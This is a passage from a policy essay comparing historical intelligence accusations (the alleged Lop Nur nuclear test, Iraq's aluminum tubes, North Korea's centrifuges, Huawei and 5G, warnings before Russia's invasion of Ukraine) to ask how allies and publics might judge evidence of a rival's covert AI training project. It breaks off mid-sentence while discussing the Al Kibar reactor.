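The size of the alleged bomb depends mostly on an assumption. The State Department estimates the yield at 10 tons, according to Rombach (2026), in *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests*, a paper for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs. That figure applies if the explosion was not muffled. If it was, analysts have to multiply it by a factor that nobody outside China can measure:

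| Assumed setting of the explosion | Reduction in the signal | Yield implied by a 10-ton signal |
|---|---|---|
| No muffling | none | 10 tons |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5 to 10 times | 50 to 100 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 200 to 400 tons |
| Cavity in salt, strongest effect on record | 70 times | 700 tons |

The factors for hard rock and salt come from a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang summarizes. The factor for tunnels comes from Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, and is based on chemical explosions. Experts also disagree on which kind of ground to assume. Liang notes that China's earlier tests took place in granite and other rock. But in a study for CSIS, *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez write that the site is built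 into a salt lake and suits decoupling.

Rombach argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. But he gets this yield by assuming that China muffled the explosion in a cavity, and the main reason to think so is the accusation that it was hiding a nuclear test. If the explosion was not muffled, 10 tons of ordinary explosives could have produced the signal. The yield estimate therefore adds little evidence of a nuclear explosion unless there is separate evidence of a cavity.

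Radioactive debris would be much better evidence, as it was in 1949. Kitov points out that material from an explosion in hard rock can seep to the surface through cracks and reveal the test, even if seismic stations miss it. In public, the American officials have based their case on the seismic signal and have not cited any debris.

The treaty also allows subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States conducts them in Nevada, and according to Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog on nuclear weapons, China probably did the same at Lop Nur. Rodgers and Bermudez add that governments have never agreed on where a permitted experiment ends and a nuclear test begins. A foreign analyst could therefore know that China had set off an explosion at Lop Nur and still be unsure whether it had broken the treaty.

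### The search for other evidence

Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial satellite images of the northern tunnel area, where China had carried out underground tests before 1996. They saw no significant activity or change between an image from March 26, 2020, and one from June 25, three days after the alleged explosion. This is weak evidence against a test, because the site is large and a small explosion deep in a tunnel might leave no mark on the surface. They also searched geological databases and found no event at Lop Nur on June 22, only an earthquake of magnitude 4.1 about 200 kilometers away.

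In longer series of images, analysts saw new roads, electrical equipment, explosives stores and extensive tunnels at the site between 2020 and 2024. But Rombach notes similar construction at the American site in Nevada and the Russian site on Novaya Zemlya, and none of this construction establishes what happens underground.

Because the test-ban organization's standard processing misses many weak events, the seismologist Ivan Kitov compared its recordings from June 21 to 23, 2020, with those of 76 known events in the region to find signals of a similar shape. The method found 30 events within several hundred kilometers of Lop Nur, 12 of them on June 22. The locations and times of day of most of them suggested open-pit mining and other industry. An analyst would still have to check the automatic results, and Kitov does not identify any of the events as a nuclear test.

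His count gives a rough idea of how common such signals are. If the ground in the region shakes slightly a dozen times a day, anyone who suspects a test on a particular date will usually find a small event to match. To be evidence of a test, the event would have to be unusual in some other way, such as its location or its waves, and NORSAR found those features hard to establish from one station.

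Even if China did carry out a nuclear test, its purpose is uncertain. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China could have been checking that its warheads would not go off by accident, improving their design, or learning to detect other countries' hidden tests. A permitted safety experiment could also have produced an unexpected nuclear yield. This happened in 1957, when an American safety test yielded 500 tons and forced the evacuation of part of the Nevada site.

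### Who believed it

China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. That reply was easy to make because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno mentioned this announcement in his speech just before he raised the alleged Chinese tests. Russia also dismissed the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*.

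Some analysts took the claim seriously because they thought the United States might be withholding evidence. Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told NPR that secret intelligence might support the claim and that it fitted the activity at the site. When NPR asked Yeaw whether the United States had anything beyond the seismic readings, he declined to answer. That left listeners to guess whether more evidence existed, based on how much they trusted American intelligence.

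Rombach's view is somewhere between NORSAR's and Washington's. He calls the evidence inconclusive, although his paper's title treats the tests as a fact. He says Germany should seriously consider the possibility that China broke the norm against testing, partly because China has offered no convincing explanation and has not answered calls for more openness. If this continues, he writes, there would be strong grounds to conclude that the event was a secret nuclear test.

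That last step seems too strong. Under President Biden, China and Russia both declined an invitation to visit the American test site, and in earlier talks China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site. A state hiding a test would be expected to act this way, but so would one that keeps most of its nuclear program secret, as China does. China may also be unable to prove that a tremor six years ago was an earthquake. Rombach's other advice, that Germany and Europe should assess the evidence independently, is easier to defend, and he says the United States could help by releasing more information.

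Weitz, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, also puts the burden on China to dispel Washington's concerns. He warns that the United States and others may otherwise start testing too.

### From public accusation to private talks

Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (September 25, 2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration had been quietly holding talks with China about its nuclear arsenal and its compliance with the test ban. Williams's *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (2026), a secondhand summary of the Journal's report, says American officials had asked China, on the sidelines of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, to respond to the allegations.

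On September 30, the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada test site. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026), a Reuters report, says the aim was to get better at detecting decoupled explosions, the kind China had allegedly used. The test also used radioactive tracers, and the Energy Department planned to use the data to check its models and refine its detection algorithms.

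The experiment might eventually help analysts interpret the 2020 recording, but that recording would still come from only one good station. The experiment also showed that a country can have a lawful reason to set off a large underground explosion at a nuclear test site. However, the United States announced its explosion the same day, while China has not acknowledged any explosion on June 22, 2020.

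A week later, CNN reported that American and Chinese officials were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) describes the Trump administration as pushing for the visits, while CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cites CNN's account that China had raised the idea first. The officials had discussed American national laboratories, their Chinese equivalents, and test sites.

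*美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), covers talks between China and the US about visiting each other's nuclear facilities. It stresses that the talks were informal and preliminary, that Reuters could not verify the US media report about them, and that the two sides had not agreed to any inspections. It presents the visits as a way to build trust and distinguishes them from the three-way arms control talks with Russia that Trump wants and China rejects. *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社), adds that Trump and Xi Jinping did not discuss the visits when they met in September.

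Rodgers and Bermudez had recommended such visits in their study of the satellite images. Given the timing, the accusation may have helped start a useful conversation without persuading anyone that it was true, but China could have had other reasons to propose the idea. A short visit in 2026 or 2027 would reveal little about an explosion in 2020 unless the visitors could choose which tunnels to enter and take samples there.

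By early December 2026, nobody had published evidence that settles what happened. Unlike a disclosure about AI, the accusation had the benefit of a treaty that at least roughly defines the offense, an international organization with its own instruments, and independent seismologists who could examine the signal. These helped outsiders see how weak the public evidence was, but could not make it stronger. The treaty allows inspections of a suspicious site only after it enters into force, which requires nine more ratifications.

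### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In 2001, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy up to 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminum. A CIA analyst concluded that they were for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate out the form that can be used in bombs. Centrifuges need strong, precisely made tubes, and Iraq was buying these in secret.

Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes were 81 millimeters wide and about 90 centimeters long, the same size as those that Iraq already used for an artillery rocket, and their walls were thicker than a centrifuge needs. Secrecy did not distinguish the two explanations either, because UN sanctions prevented Iraq from openly buying such tubes for rockets as well. (American export controls have a similar effect on chips.)

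The public heard the CIA's view first. In September 2002, after The New York Times reported on the tubes, the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said on television that they were really suited only to nuclear weapons programs. A classified assessment in October recorded the agencies' disagreement, but most Americans could not know how strongly the government's best-qualified experts doubted the claim.

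On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case against Iraq to the UN Security Council. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about the aluminum tubes, but said most American experts thought they were for centrifuges. He then argued that the tubes were made to much stricter tolerances than the United States required for comparable rockets. His own department's intelligence bureau had warned him two days earlier that this claim was wrong, because an American rocket used the same aluminum with similar tolerances.

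Many Americans found the speech persuasive. The Washington Post ran an editorial about it titled "Irrefutable", and support for an invasion rose by about five percentage points in Gallup's polls. But Powell also played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs and drawings of supposed mobile weapons laboratories, so it is unclear from the polls how much the tubes contributed. His own popularity probably helped. Several other governments were not convinced, including those of France, Germany, Russia and China, which wanted the weapons inspectors to continue.

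IAEA inspectors were already checking the claim. The agency had said in January that the tubes appeared to be for rockets, and in March, before the invasion, it reported finding no evidence of any other purpose. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons program and that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes.

Iraq had tried to buy the tubes, much as a rival might really have acquired 100,000 missing chips. The CIA was wrong about what the tubes were for, not how many there were, and the people who knew most about centrifuges had pointed out the mistake more than a year before the war.

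### North Korea's centrifuges

In October 2002, the US diplomat James Kelly told North Korean officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew they had a secret program to enrich uranium. The Americans at the meeting thought the North Koreans admitted it, and Washington said so publicly later that month. North Korea then denied having admitted to the program.

Much of the evidence concerned purchases. North Korea had sought centrifuge equipment and dealt with the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold centrifuge technology to several countries. In November, the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. That claim went well beyond the evidence of purchases, because a country can buy centrifuge parts without being able to build or run a plant.

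In April 2003, authorities stopped a ship carrying 22 tonnes of aluminum tubes from Germany, apparently bound for North Korea. Specialists found that the tubes matched the outer casing of a European centrifuge design. This was more specific evidence than the Iraqi tubes, whose size matched a rocket.

The United States and its partners soon responded to the accusation by stopping the fuel oil they had been sending North Korea under a 1994 agreement. North Korea then expelled inspectors, left the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and restarted its plutonium program, which gave it the material for its first nuclear test, in 2006. China was still unconvinced in June 2004, when a deputy foreign minister said that the United States had not presented convincing evidence that the uranium program existed.

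American officials also became less certain. In February 2007, an intelligence official told a Senate committee that the agencies had high confidence that North Korea had sought the equipment, but only medium confidence that the program still existed. That month, David Albright, a physicist who tracks nuclear programs, compared the claim about a large plant to the mistake over Iraq, since both went well beyond what aluminum tubes could show.

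In November 2010, North Korea invited Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, to its nuclear center at Yongbyon. Through a window, his hosts showed him a modern hall that they said held about 2,000 centrifuges. Hecker doubted that they could have built it so fast without years of earlier work elsewhere. The Americans had therefore been right that North Korea was pursuing enrichment, and China's doubts that the program existed now looked mistaken.

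The visit did not confirm everything the CIA had said in 2002. The North Koreans said they had begun building the hall only in 2009, several years after the date by which the CIA had expected a working plant. They also told Hecker that they were making fuel for a power reactor. He could not verify this, and the same centrifuges could make material for bombs if technicians connected them differently. Even an expert inside the building could not tell from the machines alone what their owner would use them for, and a visitor to a data center would have the same difficulty.

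### What explains the different outcomes?

The form of the evidence cannot fully explain the outcomes, because cases with the same form ended differently. Radioactive dust persuaded people that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, but a seismic signal has not settled the accusation about Lop Nur. The Americans drew a wrong conclusion about Iraq from its purchases and a partly correct one about North Korea.

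How well the evidence fitted an innocent explanation seems to be a better guide to whether the accusation was true. The mixture of fragments in 1949 was hard to explain without a bomb, and few customers other than centrifuge builders would have wanted the parts that North Korea bought. But the Iraqi tubes fitted a rocket that Iraq was known to make, and the tremor at Lop Nur fits an earthquake or a mining blast reasonably well. By this standard, a power estimate and a count of missing chips are closest to the Iraqi tubes, since both also fit a commercial data center.

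But people did not always believe the best-supported accusations. Many Americans accepted the claim about the tubes, which was wrong, and China rejected the claim about North Korea, which was largely right. The accuser's reputation and apparent motives may explain these reactions better than the evidence does. The same administration made both accusations within a few months, and after inspectors failed to find the weapons in Iraq, doubts about its other claims became easier to defend. American officials still faced those doubts in 2008, when they presented evidence of Syria's reactor. In 2026, China could answer the American accusation by pointing to Trump's wish to resume testing, before anyone had examined the signal. But reputation is a poor guide to the truth. Someone who stopped believing American claims about centrifuges after Iraq would have been wrong about North Korea.

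Independent confirmation helped most when it brought new evidence. In 1949 the British had their own samples, and in 2010 Hecker saw the centrifuges himself. In the Lop Nur case, several groups have studied largely the same weak signal without making it any clearer. Confirmation also has to come in time, and decision-makers have to want it. The invasion of Iraq went ahead even though inspectors had already rejected the centrifuge explanation for the country's tubes.

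The accused state's response also mattered. The Soviet Union claimed the weapon as its own, and North Korea showed its centrifuges to a foreign expert, probably because both wanted others to know what they could do. Iraq truthfully denied the accusation, but many people did not believe it. A state with a secret AI project might reveal it once the model was powerful enough to deter others, but by then the disclosure would have failed in its purpose.

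These four cases cannot show which of these factors mattered most because they differ in too many ways, including what the United States wanted. Truman asked other countries for nothing, while Powell was asking them to support a war. All four are American accusations, chosen here because they turned out differently. They also all concern nuclear weapons, which audiences already feared, and none of the critics argued that a secret atomic bomb would be harmless.

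## Would allied governments accept evidence that publics doubt?

In 2003 many Americans believed the case against Iraq, while the French and German governments rejected it. Allied governments can therefore be harder to convince than a public, although they usually see more of the evidence and can compare it with their own intelligence. Unlike voters, they also have to consider their dependence on the accuser, the consequences of acting, and their trade with the accused state, where they may lose an export market if they endorse the accusation.

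An ally's behavior is therefore a poor guide to its beliefs. An ally might accept the evidence and do nothing, or find the evidence unconvincing and join the sanctions anyway. Allies did something close to both when the United States campaigned against the Chinese company Huawei.

### The case against Huawei

The Chinese company Huawei makes equipment for mobile networks, including the 5G networks that European operators began to install around 2019. From 2018 the United States urged its allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G networks. American officials feared that China could use the equipment to spy, or to shut down a network in a crisis. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and a supplier has access to its equipment for years through maintenance and software updates.

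Officials who warned other countries about Huawei lacked hard evidence that China had done what they described, and asked those countries to decide on the basis of scenarios, according to Axios' *Huawei's trial by "what if"* (2020). Rühlig's *The “Huawei Saga” in Europe Revisited* (2025) also finds no proof that Huawei deliberately builds backdoors, or hidden ways into a system. An accusation based on compute would have the same weakness, because it too would concern what a rival could do with equipment that has an ordinary use.

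The possibility of misuse was enough for Australia to exclude Chinese suppliers from its 5G networks in 2018. Simeon Gilding, who had led signals intelligence and offensive cyber work at the country's signals agency, later said his colleagues assessed the risk by asking what they could do if they had the power to direct a 5G supplier, and whether anyone could stop them. *AI Geoeconomics* (Collins and Bronk, 2025) quotes his answer: "we could be awesome, no one would know". The exercise required only specialists who knew how to attack a network, not intelligence about Huawei.

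The US government at first argued that it did not need to produce hard evidence against Huawei. In late 2019 it gave classified details to allies, apparently including Britain and Germany, according to the Benton Institute's *US Officials Say Huawei Can Covertly Access Telecom Networks*. The details concerned Huawei's alleged ability to secretly use access points that equipment makers build for the police. In February 2020 the national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, said publicly that Huawei "has the capability" to reach sensitive information this way. *Senior Huawei Official Acknowledges Ability to Clandestinely Access Mobile Networks* (Lin 2020) reports that a senior Huawei official conceded this. The concession strengthened the claim about capability, but US officials still did not publish an instance of spying.

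Germany and Britain responded very differently to American intelligence about Huawei. A newspaper reported that a confidential German foreign ministry paper called the intelligence a "smoking gun", and Huawei dismissed the story as old and unfounded, according to the South China Morning Post. In January 2020 an American delegation brought a dossier to London that reportedly contained no smoking gun, according to Silicon UK's *US Evidence Of Huawei Contained ‘No Smoking Gun’*. Britain still banned Huawei's 5G equipment within six months, while Germany took more than four years to reach an agreement on restricting the company. The two governments may not have seen the same documents.

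### Why Britain changed its mind

Britain could check Huawei's products unusually closely. A center in Banbury, Oxfordshire, had examined them, including their source code, since 2010. Huawei owned the center, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, directed its work. The examiners found poor engineering that Huawei was slow to fix. The NCSC's head, Ciaran Martin, said this was not direct evidence of deliberate backdoors.

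Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen no specific evidence in Britain that China had ordered Huawei to plant anything, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020). But it had assumed since 2003 that China could do so. British specialists had therefore already taken most of the American argument about potential access into account. They disagreed with Washington about whether Britain could manage the risk. A British official who attended a meeting with an American delegation in 2019 remembered it as "five hours of shouting", according to a South China Morning Post report on a book about the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

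On January 28, 2020, Britain announced that it would keep Huawei out of the sensitive core of its 5G networks and limit it to 35% of the rest. The NCSC advised that cybersecurity alone could not justify a complete ban. A ban would leave operators with only two large suppliers, so a fault in one supplier's equipment could affect much of the country. The NCSC described the 35% figure as a judgment, not a calculation. One expert told the committee she understood the figure to be close to Huawei's existing market share, which suggests that the cost of removing equipment may have influenced the limit.

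On May 15, the United States restricted Huawei's worldwide access to chips made with American technology. The NCSC's published analysis considered four possibilities. Huawei could break the American rules, which it said it would not do. It could redesign its products around other firms' chips, which would be risky given its record, or develop chips without American tools, which would normally take decades. Washington could relent, but that seemed unlikely. The rules also appeared to stop Huawei from sending designs to Banbury, so Britain would lose its means of checking them.

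On July 14, the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. It expected the January and July restrictions together to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

| Date | What the United States did | Britain's policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Put Huawei on a trade blacklist | The NCSC reviewed its advice and still thought it could manage the risk |
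| January 2020 | Brought a dossier to London | Huawei limited to 35% outside the core |
| February 2020 | Said publicly that Huawei could secretly access networks | No change |
| May 2020 | Restricted Huawei's supply of chips | Complete exclusion from 5G by 2027 |

The UK government's official account, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, says that ministers acted in response to the sanctions, and mentions no new evidence of spying. The NCSC had also studied the 2019 blacklist and concluded that Huawei could still supply 5G equipment. This makes the official account more credible, because it shows that the NCSC did not simply change its advice whenever Washington increased the pressure.

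Politics had also changed. In March 2020 a rebellion over Huawei cut the government's majority in one vote from about 80 to 24. The House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) records a member of the ruling party telling Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, at a hearing in June that his planned telecoms law would fail unless it clearly excluded Huawei. Members also raised China's treatment of Hong Kong and of Muslims in Xinjiang. Dowden acknowledged in his July statement that ministers had taken "wider geostrategic considerations" into account. The chip analysis may therefore have given the government a respectable reason for a decision it already found convenient. Either way, the American dossier seems to have contributed little.

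In October, the Defence Committee said there was "clear evidence of collusion" between Huawei and the Chinese Communist Party's apparatus. According to Fortune (2020), Western officials had not gone that far before. Yet the same committee thought Britain could have managed the risk if not for the sanctions. An ally may therefore accept a serious accusation and still reject the remedy the accuser wants.

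The United States succeeded in Britain by changing what Huawei could supply, without first having to persuade British specialists to see the company differently. It could try something similar with a covert AI project, for example by refusing chips to any cloud company that did business with the accused state. Allies might then cooperate without believing the project existed.

### What agreement would cost

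Other European governments weighed the same arguments about Huawei and reached different conclusions. Sweden banned Chinese equipment from critical parts of its 5G networks. France issued licenses for only three to eight years, which encouraged operators to buy elsewhere. Hungary stayed open to Huawei and said there was no evidence for the concerns. A Spanish regulator told Rühlig that Spain was cautious about a ban because "we need China for our development".

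Germany had more to lose, since it accounts for about a third of the EU's trade with China. In December 2019 the Chinese ambassador warned that excluding Huawei would have "consequences", which Rühlig takes as a reference to German carmakers' sales in China. Germany's foreign ministry and intelligence agencies were skeptical of Huawei, but the chancellery, the transport ministry and the management of the federal cybersecurity agency favored keeping it. An accuser may therefore convince an ally's intelligence services and still face opposition from the ministries responsible for industry.

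American threats did not settle whether Germany would use Huawei's 5G equipment. In March 2019 the United States warned that it could not maintain its existing level of security cooperation if Germany did. Fortune (2019) reported that German agencies relied heavily on American intelligence against terrorism, so the threat was serious in principle. But the US did not carry it out, and Rühlig thinks this could weaken American influence over later German decisions.

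In July 2024 the German government finally signed agreements with the mobile operators, and the Federal Ministry of the Interior (2024) ended its examination of Chinese components. heise online's *5G Security Network* describes the agreements as the foreseeable end of Huawei's time as a core supplier in Germany, but Rühlig considers them largely symbolic and expects Chinese suppliers to keep about 60% of the radio network until at least 2028.

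Allies might suspect commercial motives even more strongly with AI. Collins and Bronk note that no American company offered a competitive alternative to Huawei's equipment, so American officials recommended Swedish and Finnish suppliers. In AI, American companies sell the chips, the cloud services and the models. Collins and Bronk also want as much of the world's AI as possible to run on American and allied technology. A European minister who heard Washington accuse a Chinese AI project could reasonably ask whether American companies would gain customers from the accusation.

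### Troops that everyone could see

In the winter of 2021–22, allies disagreed about what Russia intended. Commercial satellites and mobile phone videos showed Russian forces gathering near Ukraine. Russia did little to hide them, and hardly anyone denied that they were there. But in November 2021 a European diplomat said of an invasion, "We don't see that there is intention on Putin's part so far" (quoted in Harrington, 2022, *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*).

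Harrington, a former intelligence fellow at CSIS, argues that public sources reveal a lot about capabilities but little about intentions. When officials do not know what a foreign leader is thinking, they often substitute their own judgment. His example is Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, which governments failed to expect despite ample evidence of a military buildup.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the United States and Britain had much more evidence than satellite images. Former officials told The Intercept (2022) that American agencies had probably intercepted messages within the Russian government and military, because more people had to learn of the plans as Putin issued orders. The United States and Britain shared their warnings with allies and published some of their conclusions. Many European intelligence services still did not believe that Russia would invade,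 according to Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), a reprint of a Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews. Ukraine's president was also skeptical.

The doubters had reasons. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that French intelligence had expected the conquest of Ukraine to have a monstrous cost and had thought that Russia had other options. French intelligence assessed the war well but misjudged what Putin would decide. The CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, correctly predicted the invasion but wrongly assumed that Russia would win quickly.

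An ally could make the French mistake with a covert AI project. It might accept that a rival has 100,000 chips in a secret building, calculate correctly that the rival could not catch up with American companies, and conclude that the rival would not use the chips to try. But the rival's leaders might try anyway, because they are more optimistic or have not done the calculation.

The AI case would also be weaker than the warnings about Ukraine. Tanks near a border are plainly military, so the only dispute was whether Russia would use them. With a data center, the accuser would first have to show that the rival was training a powerful model there. An invasion also requires orders to many people, which gives foreign intelligence services many chances to intercept one, while far fewer people would probably need to know the purpose of a training run. The invasion proved the warnings right within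 months, but a training run can finish without any visible event, so an ally that had wrongly dismissed the warning might not discover its mistake until the rival used the model.

### Which allies could check a compute estimate?

Many governments could check the first steps. They can buy satellite images of a suspected building, and France, Germany, Italy and Japan have reconnaissance satellites of their own. Estimating the number of chips from the cooling equipment requires people who know how modern AI data centers work, and some allies have much more experience with such centers than others.

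Europe would find it difficult to assess such evidence. Negele, Juijn and colleagues reviewed about 300 publications for *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025) and concluded that Europe has only limited awareness of progress in the most advanced AI. They also report that Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. These findings concern Europe's general preparedness, so they do not show how well a particular intelligence agency could assess a foreign data center. But an agency would have fewer local engineers to consult who have experience with large training runs.

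Several governments now have institutes that study advanced AI. Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, and Japan, South Korea, Canada and France have created similar bodies. They specialize mainly in testing models, and a rival would not give them a secret model to test. They could still help with the last step in the argument by judging what a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP might be able to do, but intelligence agencies would have to find out whether the training run was taking place.

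Britain is probably among the allies best able to check the whole chain, since it has both GCHQ and a large AI institute. However, it shares much intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes. If its assessment relied on the same intercepted message as the American one, its agreement would not be independent confirmation. Other allies would need to know where the British evidence came from, the information both governments would be most reluctant to share.

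The most useful records for the chip count are spread across several countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, South Korean companies make much of their memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their circuits. Smuggled chips have also passed through Malaysia and other Asian countries. The governments of these countries could compare an American list of missing chips with customs records or their companies' sales records, though a chip that smugglers had relabeled might not appear in either. These governments also have a lot to lose if the accusation leads to new export controls.

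Countries that couldn't check the evidence themselves would probably watch those that could. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Britain's decision in January 2020 to accept Huawei with limits helped European governments that wanted a compromise to justify one. In 2019 a telecommunications official from northern Europe told Rühlig, "We are all watching Germany." The official expected the rest of the continent to follow its lead, but Germany took so long that most other EU countries acted first. Similarly, if one capable ally doubted the evidence or never finished assessing it, many others could have a reason to wait.

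### Specialists and the chip ledger

People who work with technical intelligence may find a record of chip shipments more convincing than a photograph. A picture of a data center adds little if they already accept that the building exists. A ledger with dates, serial numbers and buyers contains many separate claims, and an allied analyst can check some of them against records the accuser does not control. If a sample of fifty entries proved accurate, the analyst would have good reason to trust the rest, provided the accuser had not chosen the sample.

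The British decision on Huawei lends this view some support. The NCSC changed its advice because of an analysis of chip supplies, without a photograph of wrongdoing. The inspectors who investigated Syria's reactor also relied more on measurements and samples than on the published photographs. Ministers may defer to such specialists. Ben Wallace, the British defense secretary, told the June hearing that he would be the first to say "Switch it all off" if Martin reported a discovery about Huawei.

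However, the NCSC had an easier question to answer than an ally assessing a secret AI project would. The American rules were public, and Huawei answered questions about its stockpiles. The specialists had to predict whether Huawei could still supply equipment they could check, without needing to discover what China was secretly doing. They were also deciding what Britain should buy, and a buyer can refuse a product without proving the seller has done anything wrong. An ally that imposed sanctions would be punishing the rival for something it had to infer.

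Specialists would also notice the limits of a ledger. An allied chip expert could confirm every purchase and still advise ministers that the accuser had misread its purpose, much as centrifuge experts doubted the CIA's account of Iraq's aluminum tubes.

Even a government whose specialists were fully convinced would have to explain its policy at home. Britain could publish the reasoning behind its ban because that reasoning rested mostly on public trade rules. An ally convinced by secret shipping records or an informant would have to ask its voters to pay for sanctions without showing them the evidence.

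## Does the lack of a physical threat weaken the case for alarm?

Voters in an allied country may accept that the building exists and that the rival is training a powerful model in it, but still ask what the model could do to them, since nobody has aimed anything at their cities. Psychologists and pollsters can help predict whether these voters would be less alarmed than they would be by a missile. Whether that reaction would be justified depends on how a stock of chips could lead to harm.

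### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, such as bicycles, pesticides and nuclear weapons, on qualities like how familiar and how deadly they were. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) reports that two dimensions, "dread" and "unknown", explained most of the differences between hazards. A hazard scores high on dread if people think it is uncontrollable, fatal and potentially catastrophic, and if the people at risk are not the ones who benefit. It scores high on "unknown" if it is new, unobservable, poorly understood by scientists and slow to cause harm.

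Nuclear weapons scored near the top for dread. A secret training run would probably score very high on the unknown dimension, but its dread score is harder to guess. Most people know AI as a chatbot they chose to use and can close whenever they like. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated, and the unknown dimension mattered less. A government that stressed how mysterious the rival's project was might therefore make people curious without making them want sanctions.

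People can be alarmed by something that hurts nobody. Slovic's example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which caused no immediate deaths but led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power. He argued that people treat such an accident as a signal of what else could go wrong, especially when they don't understand the technology. But people already associated nuclear power with the bomb, and data centers have no such association. Slovic's ratings also concerned technologies in general, so they don't show how much more people would dread a technology with a hostile owner.

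### Attacks that kill nobody

Experiments on cyberattacks are a closer comparison, because a cyberattack also takes place inside computers and may or may not cause physical harm. In a 2017 study of the American public, Sarah Kreps and Debak Das varied the consequences of a fictional cyberattack and how certain it was who was behind it. Support for retaliatory airstrikes was much higher when the attack killed Americans than when it caused economic damage.

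In a later study by Ryan Shandler and colleagues, about 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Israel watched television news reports of fictional attacks on critical infrastructure. Some of the attacks were cyberattacks and others were conventional, and only some killed people. Among the cyberattacks, only the lethal ones produced strong support for military retaliation.

Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects. So even if a government convinced people that an AI model could do as much damage as a missile, they might react less strongly to the model.

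A training run that has not yet harmed anyone would presumably provoke less support for force than any of these attacks. But all three experiments asked about retaliation, and a government exposing a covert AI project would more likely ask for sanctions or inspections. Kreps and Das also found that when both American political parties agreed on who was responsible for the attack, support rose less than it did after deaths, but for a wider range of responses. For such measures, an opposition leader who had seen and endorsed the evidence might therefore help the government more than a frightening account of what the model could do.

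Shandler and colleagues also found that anger explained the link between the attacks and support for retaliation better than anxiety or a sense of threat did. People get angry at someone who has wronged them, and a rival that has only trained a model may not seem to have wronged anyone. If the rival had promised not to train it, or had lied about the building, people would have a reason for anger even without casualties, though the experiments did not test this.

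### A public that already worries about AI

Many people are already uneasy about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50% of Americans said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, while 10% were more excited than concerned. In a poll of 2,000 Americans that the Future of Life Institute published that October, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such limits, which may have influenced its questions, but Pew does not campaign for them and also found widespread concern.

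Allied publics vary more. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed in the spring of 2025, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, but in South Korea only 16% were. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Many people in these countries would therefore distrust the rival, but quite a few would also distrust an American accuser.

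Data centers have also become unpopular. In September 2025, a poll by Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate, found that only 44% of Americans would welcome one near their home. But people tend to oppose local data centers over electricity bills, water and noise, which don't make a building in a rival's remote province frightening. A campaign against data centers at home could even make the accusation seem ordinary, because people would think of the foreign site as another noisy building full of computers.

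General worry about AI probably makes people more willing to listen to a warning, but much of that worry may be about jobs, misinformation or their own country's companies rather than a rival's data center.

### How far is each threat from harm?

A missile also has to go through several steps before it hurts anyone. When President Kennedy announced the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, American analysts had not confirmed that nuclear warheads were on the island. But Kennedy could say that the missiles had a range of more than 1,000 nautical miles, enough to reach Washington or Mexico City, so people could work out whether they lived within range.

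The reactor at Al Kibar was several steps further from harm, and the United States could not identify a plant to extract its plutonium. Even so, physics gives a fairly firm link between such a reactor and a bomb. Reactors of this type produce about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat per day:

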